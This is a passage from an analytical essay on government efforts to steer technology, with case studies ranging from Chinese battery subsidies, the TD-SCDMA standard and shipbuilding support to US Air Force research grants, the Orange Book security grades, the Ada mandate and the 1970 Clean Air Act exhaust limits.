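In 2018 the basic subsidy for a car with a range of 350 kilometres was 45,000 yuan. Before other adjustments, the car would get 27,000 yuan with a 115 Wh/kg battery pack and 54,000 yuan with a 160 Wh/kg pack.

Carmakers responded quickly. *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that nickel-based batteries rose from 22.8 per cent of newly installed capacity in 2016 to 43.5 per cent in 2017 and 54.1 per cent in the first nine months of 2018. By 2019 their installed capacity was more than double that of iron phosphate batteries.

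In June 2019 the government cut the subsidies sharply. The Roewe eRX5, a popular battery car, had qualified for 49,500 yuan under the 2018 rules but now got 14,400. The minimum density rose to 125 Wh/kg, but makers would lose less subsidy by ignoring it. In the example above, a maker that kept its 115 Wh/kg pack would have received 27,000 yuan less than one using the densest pack in 2018, and 18,000 less in 2019.

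Iron phosphate was also improving. BYD's "blade" battery fitted more of it into the same pack. The government kept the minimum energy density at 125 Wh/kg in 2020, which gave iron-phosphate makers time to catch up. Fires in cars with nickel-based batteries worried buyers. In January 2021 Caixin's *China's Electric-Vehicle Makers Switching to Cheaper Batteries as Subsidy Cut Looms* reported that carmakers were turning to iron phosphate to save money, and in July iron phosphate overtook nickel-based batteries again.

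The timing of both shifts suggests that the subsidies mattered, and Bloomberg News dates the revival of iron phosphate to the 2019 cut. But no study compares carmakers under the density rule with similar ones outside it. Some carmakers would have moved to nickel anyway because private buyers wanted longer range, and some would have returned to iron phosphate anyway as it improved.

The rule is hard to defend as a good choice of path. It rewarded energy density but not low cost or fire safety, even though officials considered nickel-based batteries too dangerous for buses. Like the word error rate in DARPA's speech tests, energy density looked like a neutral measure but favoured one design. The best defence of the rule is that it also pushed iron-phosphate makers to improve, perhaps faster than they would have without it.

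The push towards plug-in cars lasted longer than the push towards nickel batteries. Cheaper batteries and more charging stations help every later plug-in car, whichever battery it uses. Carmakers could switch battery types much more easily than they could give up plug-in cars, and large suppliers such as CATL made both types. A temporary subsidy is unlikely to keep a field on a path if leaving it is easy.

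### TD-SCDMA, a path chosen and enforced

China's government was much more direct about third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which brought faster internet access to phones. It backed a domestic standard called TD-SCDMA, which a government research institute had developed with technology from Siemens. TD-SCDMA switches rapidly between sending and receiving on the same radio frequency, while its two main rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, use a separate frequency for each.

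Marukawa (2014), in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*, explains why Chinese officials wanted their own mobile phone standard. Helped by strong protection, Chinese brands had won 55 per cent of the home handset market by 2003, but they soon lost ground to companies such as Nokia. The information industry ministry concluded that China needed to control the core technology. Foreign companies that had no part in designing GSM were paying 6 to 10 per cent of a handset's price in patent fees.

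The ministry provided 700 million yuan to develop TD-SCDMA and reserved 155 megahertz of radio spectrum for it, compared with 180 megahertz for its two rivals combined. It also refused to let anyone offer 3G service on the rival standards until TD-SCDMA was ready. As a result, 3G began in China only in 2009, eight years after W-CDMA entered service elsewhere. China Mobile, the largest operator, preferred W-CDMA because it worked well with the company's existing GSM network, but the ministry made the company use TD-SCDMA.

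At the end of 2009 China Mobile had more than 70 per cent of China's second-generation subscribers but only 3.4 million 3G subscribers. By the end of 2012 it had 87.9 million on 3G, about 38 per cent of the national total. Marukawa blames a shortage of handsets for TD-SCDMA, the 3G standard China Mobile used, when manufacturers already made many models for the rival standards. But GSMA Intelligence, a telecoms research group, found that China Telecom was also slow to move its customers to 3G even though it used a rival standard, CDMA2000, so TD-SCDMA cannot be the whole explanation.

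China Mobile's subscribers more than doubled in 2013, to 191.6 million, just as the standard was becoming obsolete. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the network's cost at 188 billion yuan, or about 200 billion with handsets and marketing. That year China Mobile decided to stop expanding the network and concentrate on 4G, as Kinney reported in *RIP*.

Defenders say that TD-SCDMA prepared Chinese companies for later standards. In *A Comprehensive Survey of TDD-Based Mobile Communication Systems*, Chen, Sun and colleagues trace the 4G standard TD-LTE, and then 5G, back to it. They work for Datang, the state company that developed TD-SCDMA, so they have an interest in this account, but it has some merit. Like TD-SCDMA, TD-LTE and many 5G networks use one frequency for sending and receiving. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted TD-LTE. Huawei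 now ranks first among holders of 5G patents, according to an analysis that MLex (2026) reports.

TD-LTE's success has other explanations, though. It is a variant of LTE, the world's main 4G standard, and manufacturers could make phones that worked on both TD-LTE and the main variant. The regulator also pushed all three Chinese operators towards the domestic version by withholding licences for the main variant until February 2015, more than a year after licensing TD-LTE. Huawei had sold W-CDMA equipment around the world, so it could have learned much of what it needed without TD-SCDMA.

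Marukawa adds that owning a standard was becoming less valuable anyway. When one phone works on five kinds of network, a patent holder that charges too much will lose customers to another standard. Apple took no part in designing the early mobile standards and still overtook Nokia, which had been central to them.

Operators supported Europe's GSM standard, but China's ministry overruled the operator that would have to build the network. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of whether the path was good, as it was for CII's computers in France.

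### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

The most detailed study of a Chinese industrial policy is about shipbuilding. China publishes little about its subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them. They used data on shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to estimate what it cost each yard to build ships, expand or enter the industry. When these costs fell after 2006 by more than the yards' own characteristics or foreign experience could explain, they attributed the difference to subsidies, though it may have had another cause. They then simulated the world industry with and without the subsidies.

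China's support for its shipbuilders was worth an estimated 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion. It raised investment by 140 per cent, the entry of new firms by 120 per cent, and China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent. About 70 per cent of the expansion was business taken from Japan and South Korea. But each 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the shipbuilders' lifetime profits.

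The main reason was that China spent 431 billion yuan helping new firms enter the industry, which attracted many small, inefficient shipyards. When demand collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, many yards stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment did better because large, efficient yards used them most. They raised the industry's revenue by 1.53 yuan for each yuan spent, although revenue is much easier to raise than profit.

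The government later stopped new firms from entering and limited its help to a "White List" of approved yards. This raised the return on that help, but the list favoured state-owned companies over some of the most efficient yards. In the simulations, the best policy spent more in slumps and less in booms, when expanding a yard is expensive.

### Did Made in China 2025 make firms more productive?

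Made in China 2025, launched in 2015, covers ten broad groups of industries, from robots and aircraft to farm machinery. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) tested the plan's effect on companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges. SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?* summarises the 2024 version of the study, which covers 1,657 manufacturers from 2011 to 2018.

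The researchers searched annual reports for mentions of the programme, and separately identified firms that disclosed government money linked to it. Participants were already larger and more productive than other firms before 2015, so the researchers compared how much each group changed afterwards. Participants received more innovation subsidies, but no more subsidies in total, and they raised their research spending relative to sales. The study found few clear gains in patents or productivity.

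The study is a weak test of Made in China 2025's long-run value. Three years is a short time for research to produce a better product, and the sample leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei. The comparison firms also received subsidies, so the study measures only what the programme added to other support.

China's direct subsidies to listed companies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and co-authors found that less productive firms tended to get more of this money, and that it seemed to slow their later productivity growth. Even subsidies labelled for research did not raise productivity. Subsidies were associated with higher employment, so some officials may have been paying for jobs.

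The results are better for electric cars. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024) studied carmakers and battery producers around the world. They found that a 10 per cent increase in financial incentives for electric vehicles led to about 4 per cent more innovation in that technology, so the incentives at least moved research in the intended direction.

### The strategic defence

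Estimates of China's annual spending on industrial policy range from 1.7 to 5 per cent of its output. Supporters can argue that profit and productivity are the wrong measures, because the government also wants secure supplies, military strength and freedom from foreign pressure.

Barwick and colleagues considered this reply in their shipbuilding study. A larger world fleet cut freight rates by an estimated 6 per cent and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year. The subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year, so China would recover the money if it gained about 8 cents from each extra dollar of trade. The study did not estimate the actual gain, and other countries benefit from cheaper shipping too. Barwick and colleagues also found that military shipbuilding grew severalfold, mostly at state-owned yards that also build commercial ships, but their data are too limited to show that the subsidies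 caused this growth.

Even a government that cares only about strategic strength has reason to avoid waste. China could have developed a large shipbuilding industry without paying so many inefficient yards to open. Its subsidies have also provoked retaliation from trading partners.

Supporters have a stronger case in electric vehicles. ITIF (2024), an American think tank critical of Chinese trade practices, puts the subsidies at more than $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, but also credits competition among Chinese companies for their success. China kept about 93 per cent of the benefits of its electric-car subsidies because it imported few cars and made its own batteries. Learning probably explains much of the contrast with ships. Battery makers cut their costs as they gained experience, whereas the shipbuilding study found no evidence of learning across the industry.

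## Does it help to name the technology in advance?

A government that names the technology it wants relies on its officials to know what is worth building, while one that issues an open call relies on the applicants. MITI and DARPA differed in too many ways for their histories to show which approach works better. But from 2018 the US Air Force ran both kinds of call side by side. Its open grants led to more military contracts and private investment, while its grants for specified technologies did not increase either.

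### Two kinds of call at the Air Force

The Air Force gives research grants to small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress authorised in 1982. Its calls for proposals traditionally described a narrow product, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added an open call, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

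Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, measured what each kind of grant achieved. To separate the grant's effect from the winners' own strengths, which the ARPA-E study could not do, they used the way the Air Force picks winners:

1. Evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects, and the Air Force adds up the scores.
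2. The Air Force funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money for that call runs out.
3. The researchers compare firms just above the award line with firms just below it.

Firms close to the line are nearly alike, and the budget decides which side they fall on. Suppose 20 of every 100 firms just above the line later win a military contract, compared with 10 of every 100 just below. The grant would then have raised a firm's chances by about 10 percentage points. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if evaluators could push their favourites over the line, but no single evaluator controlled the total score, and Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of firms just above the line.

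Their main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the programme. Of these, 1,227 answered specified calls and 1,056 answered open ones. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of a specified grant (points) | Effect of an open grant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
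| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Two or more grants from the same programme | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

The contracts matter most to the Air Force, because it cannot put a technology from the programme into use without one. Venture capital is a sign that a product may also sell to private customers. Specified grants had no positive effect on either. They seem mainly to have helped firms win more grants, although the evidence for this is weaker. Open grants did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months.

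The figures are uncertain. The estimated gap between open and specified grants in later military contracts was 20 points, but the margin of error ranged from about 1 to 39 points. An earlier draft, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021, revised 2023), used a larger set of firms and put the gains from open grants at 9.8 points for contracts and only 6 for venture capital. It also estimated that an open competition brought the Air Force about $700,000 more in net benefits than an equivalent specified one.

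### Was it the call or the companies?

Open calls attracted different firms. Almost 10 per cent of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2 per cent of applicants to specified calls. If these firms simply made better use of any grant, the Air Force could have kept its specified calls and invited them to apply.

In one test, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified call before trying an open one. An open grant raised these firms' chances of getting a military contract by about 15 percentage points, so the benefit was not confined to newcomers. The effect on venture capital was about half as large as in the main sample, and they could not rule out chance after allowing for the firms' age, size and technology. The kind of firm that applies may therefore explain part of the venture capital effect.

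They also compared specified calls with one another. They used software to measure how much the proposals for each call differed, and treated calls with more varied proposals as looser. Grants from the looser calls led to more patents than grants from the narrow ones. Variety is only a rough measure of looseness, since a narrow call may also draw varied proposals when nobody knows how to solve the problem.

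Howell's earlier study of similar grants from the US Department of Energy found strong benefits. That department names subjects, but broad ones, such as underground sources of energy. Naming a field may therefore do little harm, but specifying the product wastes what applicants know about their own technology. Howell and colleagues think the open calls worked because firms could offer things the Air Force did not know existed.

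The study is a limited guide to steering. All the firms were small, and the open calls favoured dual-use products, which have both military and civilian buyers. Many applicants were adapting something they already planned to sell. If a government wants a design that private customers will not pay for, an open call may attract few proposals for it, and we cannot tell from the study whether a call that specified the design would do better.

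The researchers didn't measure safety either. A grant that made a product less dangerous but no easier to sell would look like a failure in their data. One of them, Rathje, also worked for the Air Force, whose reform the study found successful.

### The price of moving a scientist

A specified call can change a field's direction only if people switch to the subject it names. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, let most applicants choose their own topics but also set money aside for particular subjects, such as new methods for studying the microbes in the human body. Officials often use these specified calls to fund subjects that scientists have neglected.

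*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses the calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using software, and measured how a scientist's chance of applying depended on that similarity and on the money available. If moving a call one step closer to a scientist's field attracts as many applications as doubling the money, then getting the scientist to move one step away should take twice the money.

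The NIH would actually have to pay more, offering about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much values vary). An abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For this virologist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. Moving from logic programming to neural networks in the 1980s would have been a much larger change.

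*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that similarity's effect on applications was roughly 100 times larger for the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the call's topic than for those at the 80th percentile. A specified call therefore mainly recruits people who already do very similar work, so a government that names a path with few specialists will at first have few people to fund.

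Still, Myers found that the scientists who pursued specified calls were more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost. This looks more favourable than the Air Force result, but NIH calls are usually much broader than a request for one kind of coating. When Congress asked for work on Zika in 2016, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call covering many dangerous microbes.

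### Changing the price of the alternative

A government can also redirect technology without choosing a design, by taxing the harm it wants to reduce. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied whether fuel prices affect what carmakers invent. It used patents from 80 countries and focused on the more valuable inventions, which firms had protected in Europe, Japan and the United States. Patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars counted as clean, and patents on combustion engines as dirty.

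Carmakers all face the same world oil price, but fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company depends on different markets. If fuel costs $2 a litre in country A and $1 in country B, a company that depends on A for 80 per cent of its business and B for the rest faces an average price of $1.80, while one that depends on A for only 20 per cent faces $1.20. If A then raises its tax by 50 cents, the average rises by 40 cents for the first company but only 10 cents for the second. A worldwide change, such as a better battery, would affect both companies, so if the first shifts further towards clean patents than the second, the tax is a likely reason.

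Aghion and colleagues found that companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies with many patents in either combustion engines or clean technology also tended to keep patenting in the same field. The work of other companies in the same country influenced inventors too. These effects can produce lock-in, so a tax has to be high enough to overcome the industry's accumulated knowledge of engines. But they also mean that a successful push toward clean technology can continue to have an effect, because inventors build on the knowledge it produces.

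A fuel tax leaves more options open than the Chinese subsidies did, because it rewards any car that burns less fuel, including an ordinary hybrid. It can also encourage research on more efficient petrol engines, although in Aghion and colleagues' theoretical model such research may rise or fall, because more expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable but shrinks the market for petrol cars.

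Drivers pay for this kind of steering whenever they fill up, so its cost is easy to see. But the incentive can also come from buyers' preferences and competition, not just taxes. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, a later study of car patents, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues estimated that a realistic increase in buyers' concern for the environment, combined with more competition, could increase green innovation as much as a major rise in fuel prices.

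Both methods work only if people can identify the harm. A government can tax petrol by the litre, and a buyer can tell an electric car from a petrol one. Taxing the chance of a rare accident is much harder, particularly when nobody agrees how likely each design is to cause one.

### Paying for several paths

When nobody knows which path is best, a government can fund several at once, as DARPA often did with competing teams. While at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson worked out when this makes sense. He set out the argument in a memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), and developed it in a 1961 article.

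Suppose each path has a probability p of working, and that the paths succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n paths works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five paths each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the probability that all of them fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore 67 per cent, even though each path will probably fail.

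Each new path adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because an earlier path may already have succeeded. The first adds 20 percentage points and the fifth only 8. If a success is worth $100 million and each path costs $5 million to try, a government should fund seven, since an eighth would add only $4.2 million in expected value. If each path costs $15 million, it should fund two.

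*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are greater and when each approach is less likely to succeed. In Scherer's example, four paths would be enough if each had a 50 per cent chance of success and cost $5 million. The rule has a limit, because a path with a 4 per cent chance would not be worth $5 million even on its own.

The calculation also depends heavily on the paths being independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each path has a 50 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each path still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but adding more soon brings little benefit, because the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 40 per cent.

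| Number of paths | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

The three military applications in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had this weakness, since they all needed large, fast expert systems. An open call does not guarantee variety either. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many possible ways of attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge. Applicants who read the same papers may all propose the approach that currently looks best. A government that wants independent paths may therefore have to name several of them, or reserve some money for approaches that few applicants propose.

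The government could instead try the paths one at a time and stop at the first success. With five paths at 20 per cent each, it would pay for 3.4 trials on average, not five. But if each trial took two years, it might wait ten years for an answer. It is often sensible to combine the two approaches by starting several paths cheaply and dropping the weaker ones as more is learned. Nelson thought parallel work suited the Air Force best when it wanted a large advance, was very unsure which approach to take, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* adds that it might even be worth finishing several competing systems and testing them before ordering one.

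### Why governments keep paying for a failing choice

Nelson's method works only if the government drops paths that disappoint. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six large American programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. They considered only the satellite programme a clear success. The solar programme made good technical progress before the government cut it back, and they judged the other four failures.

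Cohen and Noll attribute much of this to how political support grows. Early research costs little and employs few people, so most politicians have no reason to defend it. Once officials choose a design and start building, they sign large contracts with companies across the country. Workers and suppliers then depend on the project, and their representatives in Congress have a reason to protect it. Bad news about its cost or usefulness often arrives only after this support has formed.

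The Clinch River breeder reactor, for example, was supposed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used, which would have been valuable if uranium had become scarce. But in the 1970s demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, and uranium stayed plentiful. Meanwhile, the estimated cost rose from about $700 million to more than $3 billion. President Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until 1983.

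A government should sometimes finish a project even after its cost has risen. If it has spent $1 billion, needs another $1 billion to finish, and expects benefits worth $1.5 billion, it should finish, even though it will lose money overall. At Clinch River, however, the expected benefits had also shrunk.

Cohen and Noll chose six prominent programmes, so the failure rate among them is weak evidence about government research in general. Political pressure from local contractors also cannot explain every case in which a programme survived. MITI, for example, kept building its logic machine mainly because it had promised the Ministry of Finance that it would. But the American cases show that survival can depend on something other than results, since the breeder reactor continued after the satellite programme had ended and most of the solar budget had been cut.

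This is another argument for small trials, because a $50,000 grant gives few people a reason to defend it. But small projects are also easier to cut when they are going well, and a politician looking for savings can easily call parallel paths duplication. A government that wants to keep several paths open may need to protect the projects' combined budget while leaving its managers free to stop any one of them.

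## Have states moved a field onto a safer or more checkable design?

Research money can help engineers develop a safer design, but manufacturers still have to adopt it, and customers may not pay extra for it. The clearest success is the limit on car exhaust that the US Congress passed in 1970, which applied to every carmaker and led to the catalytic converter. Two attempts to make computers and software safer through military purchasing did worse, because the military bought too little to change what companies made for everyone else.

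### Grading computers for security

By 1970 the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, occasionally had to process secret missions on a mainframe that people without clearances also used. Expert advisers reported that no existing computer could safely be shared this way. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what followed. Steven Lipner worked on the problem from the start, first at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and later at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

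Researchers proposed a security kernel, a small part of the operating system that checks every request for data. The smaller it is, the easier it is to examine in full. The kernel enforces two rules. A program working for someone with a Secret clearance may not read Top Secret files, and while it has a Secret file open, it may not write to an unclassified one. The second rule guards against a hidden malicious program that copies secrets into files anyone can read.

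In 1983 a new centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial computer systems.

| Grade | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files |
| C2 | Finer control, a record of who did what, and no leftover data from deleted files |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, and the two rules above |
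| B2 | A mathematical model of what "secure" means for the system |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model |
| A1 | A formal proof, made with approved software, that the design fits the model |

An A1 proof covered the design but not the finished program, so the code could still contain mistakes. The centre had planned a higher grade that also required proofs of the code, but the tools of the time could not handle such large programs.

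The centre expected companies to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then compete for the higher grades. But companies found the evaluations slow and hard to predict. An early draft had given IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but RACF received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear the data that deleted files left behind. IBM's engineers thought that clearing this data would slow the computer too much.

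Evaluators and companies also argued about which parts of a system the criteria covered. One entry in their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators demanded far more design documentation than companies thought the lower grades required, and some companies hired contractors to write it.

The higher grades took even longer. DEC started work on an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 but began full tests with customers only in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 statements, compared with about 1,000 instructions in the Air Force's first demonstration kernel. By the time those tests began, the VAX model it ran on was slow for its price, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. MITI's logic machines had fallen behind similarly.

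DEC cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that too few customers would buy the kernel. Some of the engineers disagreed, but other companies also had trouble selling high-security systems. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of its original A1 system, and IBM gave away a B2 operating system that it no longer wanted to market. The government shrank the market further by restricting exports of B3 and A1 systems, even to allies. DEC's engineering was good enough that Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko were still drawing lessons from the design in 2012, in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

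The NSA centre had lowered its target before DEC cancelled its kernel. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations. Of these, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above.

Most major companies got their operating systems graded C2, and the features C2 required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into designs that customers never used. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system built on the two rules was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting some programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee.

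In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and it became clear that graded products withstood attack no better than ungraded ones. This is evidence against the lower grades, but it is little evidence about A1, because so few people used A1 systems.

### The military's own programming language

The US Department of Defense also tried to improve its software by choosing the language it was written in. In the early 1970s, by one widely cited estimate, the department's software used at least 450 languages and dialects, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. The department commissioned a common language, Ada, that would also encourage more careful programming. In Ada, a programmer can declare that an altitude must lie between 0 and 60,000 feet. If a calculation produces a value outside that range, the program will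 normally raise an error, whereas a C program would usually continue with the wrong value.

In 1983 the US Department of Defense required Ada for all new mission-critical software, such as the software in weapons, and in 1987 it extended the requirement to most of its other software. Projects needed a waiver from a senior official to use another language. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that many projects ignored the waiver rule. Officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. But in 1994, 33 per cent of the mission-critical code written in Ada and comparable languages was in Ada, while 22 per cent was in C, which the department had never approved. Some of this code was older than the Ada requirement, but far too much was newer for 31 waivers to cover.

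Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada even where it was a poor choice. Officials granted most requests, but they would have had too little expertise to judge the cases if every project had applied.

The first good Ada compilers appeared several years after the language's release in 1980, and even these were slow, unreliable and expensive. Commercial software usually came with a ready-made interface for C programs, but the Ada interface arrived months or years later, if at all. Few companies outside the military and related fields such as aviation adopted Ada. By the mid-1990s it accounted for about 2 per cent of American applications, and only 6 of the top 53 American computer science departments taught it.

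The department ended up with fewer programming languages, but the National Research Council could not tell how much of this was due to the rule. C had spread through the military without official support, and the whole industry was settling on fewer languages. The council thought the rule had helped with weapons software, which had no commercial equivalent, but had often done harm elsewhere.

Emmett Paige, an assistant secretary of defense, ended the requirement on 29 April 1997 in his memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997). The council had wanted the department to keep supporting Ada, and *Ada* (Hamilton and Pape, 2017) calls the council's case compelling. Both the council and Hamilton had some stake in the language, since two members of the council's committee came from firms that sold Ada products and Hamilton had run the Pentagon's Ada office.

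### Languages that prevent memory errors

Since 2022, American agencies have again promoted safer programming languages, this time mostly through advice. They warn that C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. If a program stores ten characters and an attacker tricks it into returning an eleventh, that character may be part of someone's password. Java, Python and Rust prevent most such errors. Java and Python use extra memory or processing time to do so, but Rust makes most of its checks before the program runs, so it can be about as fast as C.

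The US government has promoted memory-safe languages through nonbinding recommendations. The NSA issued one in November 2022, and the White House followed in February 2024. The cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI then urged companies that make software for critical infrastructure to publish, by the start of 2026, their plans for reducing memory errors.

Google reports that memory errors made up 76 per cent of the security flaws in Android, its phone operating system, in 2019, and less than 20 per cent in 2025. Over that period it wrote a growing share of its new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. It estimates that its Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Rust code is newer and does different jobs, but those differences could hardly account for such a large gap.

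Rust is spreading elsewhere too. About 15 per cent of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had used it in the past year, and 22 per cent had used C. In December 2025 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, agreed that the use of Rust in its core was no longer experimental.

The government's advice cannot have started this change, because Google began its shift in 2019, but the advice may have encouraged other companies to follow. Unlike Ada in the 1980s, Rust had a free compiler and enthusiastic early users, and companies could add it to an existing C program one piece at a time. Companies also gain directly from having fewer flaws to fix. Old code is the harder problem, since rewriting it costs money and can introduce new mistakes.

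### An exhaust limit that no car could meet

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models. Lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not exist yet, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. The limit was therefore a technology-forcing rule, and the American research organisation Equitable Growth (2016) describes the Act as probably the country's most famous law of that kind.

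The law limited how much pollution cars could emit and let carmakers decide how to meet the limit. Most used the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that help turn the pollutants into carbon dioxide and water.

The Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, delay the limit by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet it and effective technology was not available. Volvo and four American companies applied in 1972, and Ruckelshaus refused them all. The American companies appealed, and in February 1973 a court told him to reconsider, because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

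The EPA had trouble finding out what the carmakers could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a 1969 legal settlement had barred them from sharing research on emission controls, so the agency had to gather information through hearings. In 1973 every carmaker said catalysts were not ready to meet the limit, and Chrysler predicted many would fail on the road. Ford and General Motors were more hopeful and thought they could fit catalysts to cars sold in California.

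Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 but set interim limits. The Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints the ruling, which gives these figures:

| | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 |
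| 1975 interim limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

California made up about 10 per cent of the American car market, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce catalysts there without risking their entire output. The state had proposed a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but Ruckelshaus set it at 9 so that carmakers would need catalysts. The limit therefore favoured catalysts, much as China's energy-density rule favoured nickel batteries, but it still allowed other methods. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell new kinds of engine that could meet strict limits without a catalyst.

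Almost every carmaker fitted catalysts to 1975 models, in other states as well as California. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA had to make sure drivers could buy unleaded fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the EPA's rules on unleaded petrol to 1974.

The original limits took much longer to take effect. Congress and the EPA postponed them several more times, and in 1977 Congress set a new timetable that required cars to meet the hydrocarbon limit from the 1980 model year and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, five and six years late. Carmakers then adopted converters that also removed nitrogen oxides, although Congress had relaxed the planned limit on those. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, published by an environmental research institute, also describes court disputes that badly hampered enforcement.

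There is a strong case that the law caused the change. A driver who pays for a cleaner car gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so carmakers had little reason to fit catalysts without a rule. They adopted the equipment when the limits tightened, in 1975 and again around 1980. It was expensive, but every carmaker selling in the American market had to meet the same limits.

It is less certain that the catalyst was the best path. Ruckelshaus acknowledged that some alternative engines might be better in the long term. But nobody at the hearings seriously argued that the industry could build enough of them to meet demand in 1975. The early deadline therefore favoured a device that companies could add to the engines they already made. A later deadline might have given new engines more of a chance, but it would have meant more years of dirty air.

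Technology-forcing rules don't always work this quickly. In 1969, the US Department of Transportation began developing a safety regulation that eventually led to airbags, but airbags became compulsory in all new American cars only in the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare this regulation with the exhaust limits. They argue that how a government implements such a rule strongly affects which technologies companies develop and how widely those technologies spread.

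### How a submarine reactor came to dominate nuclear power

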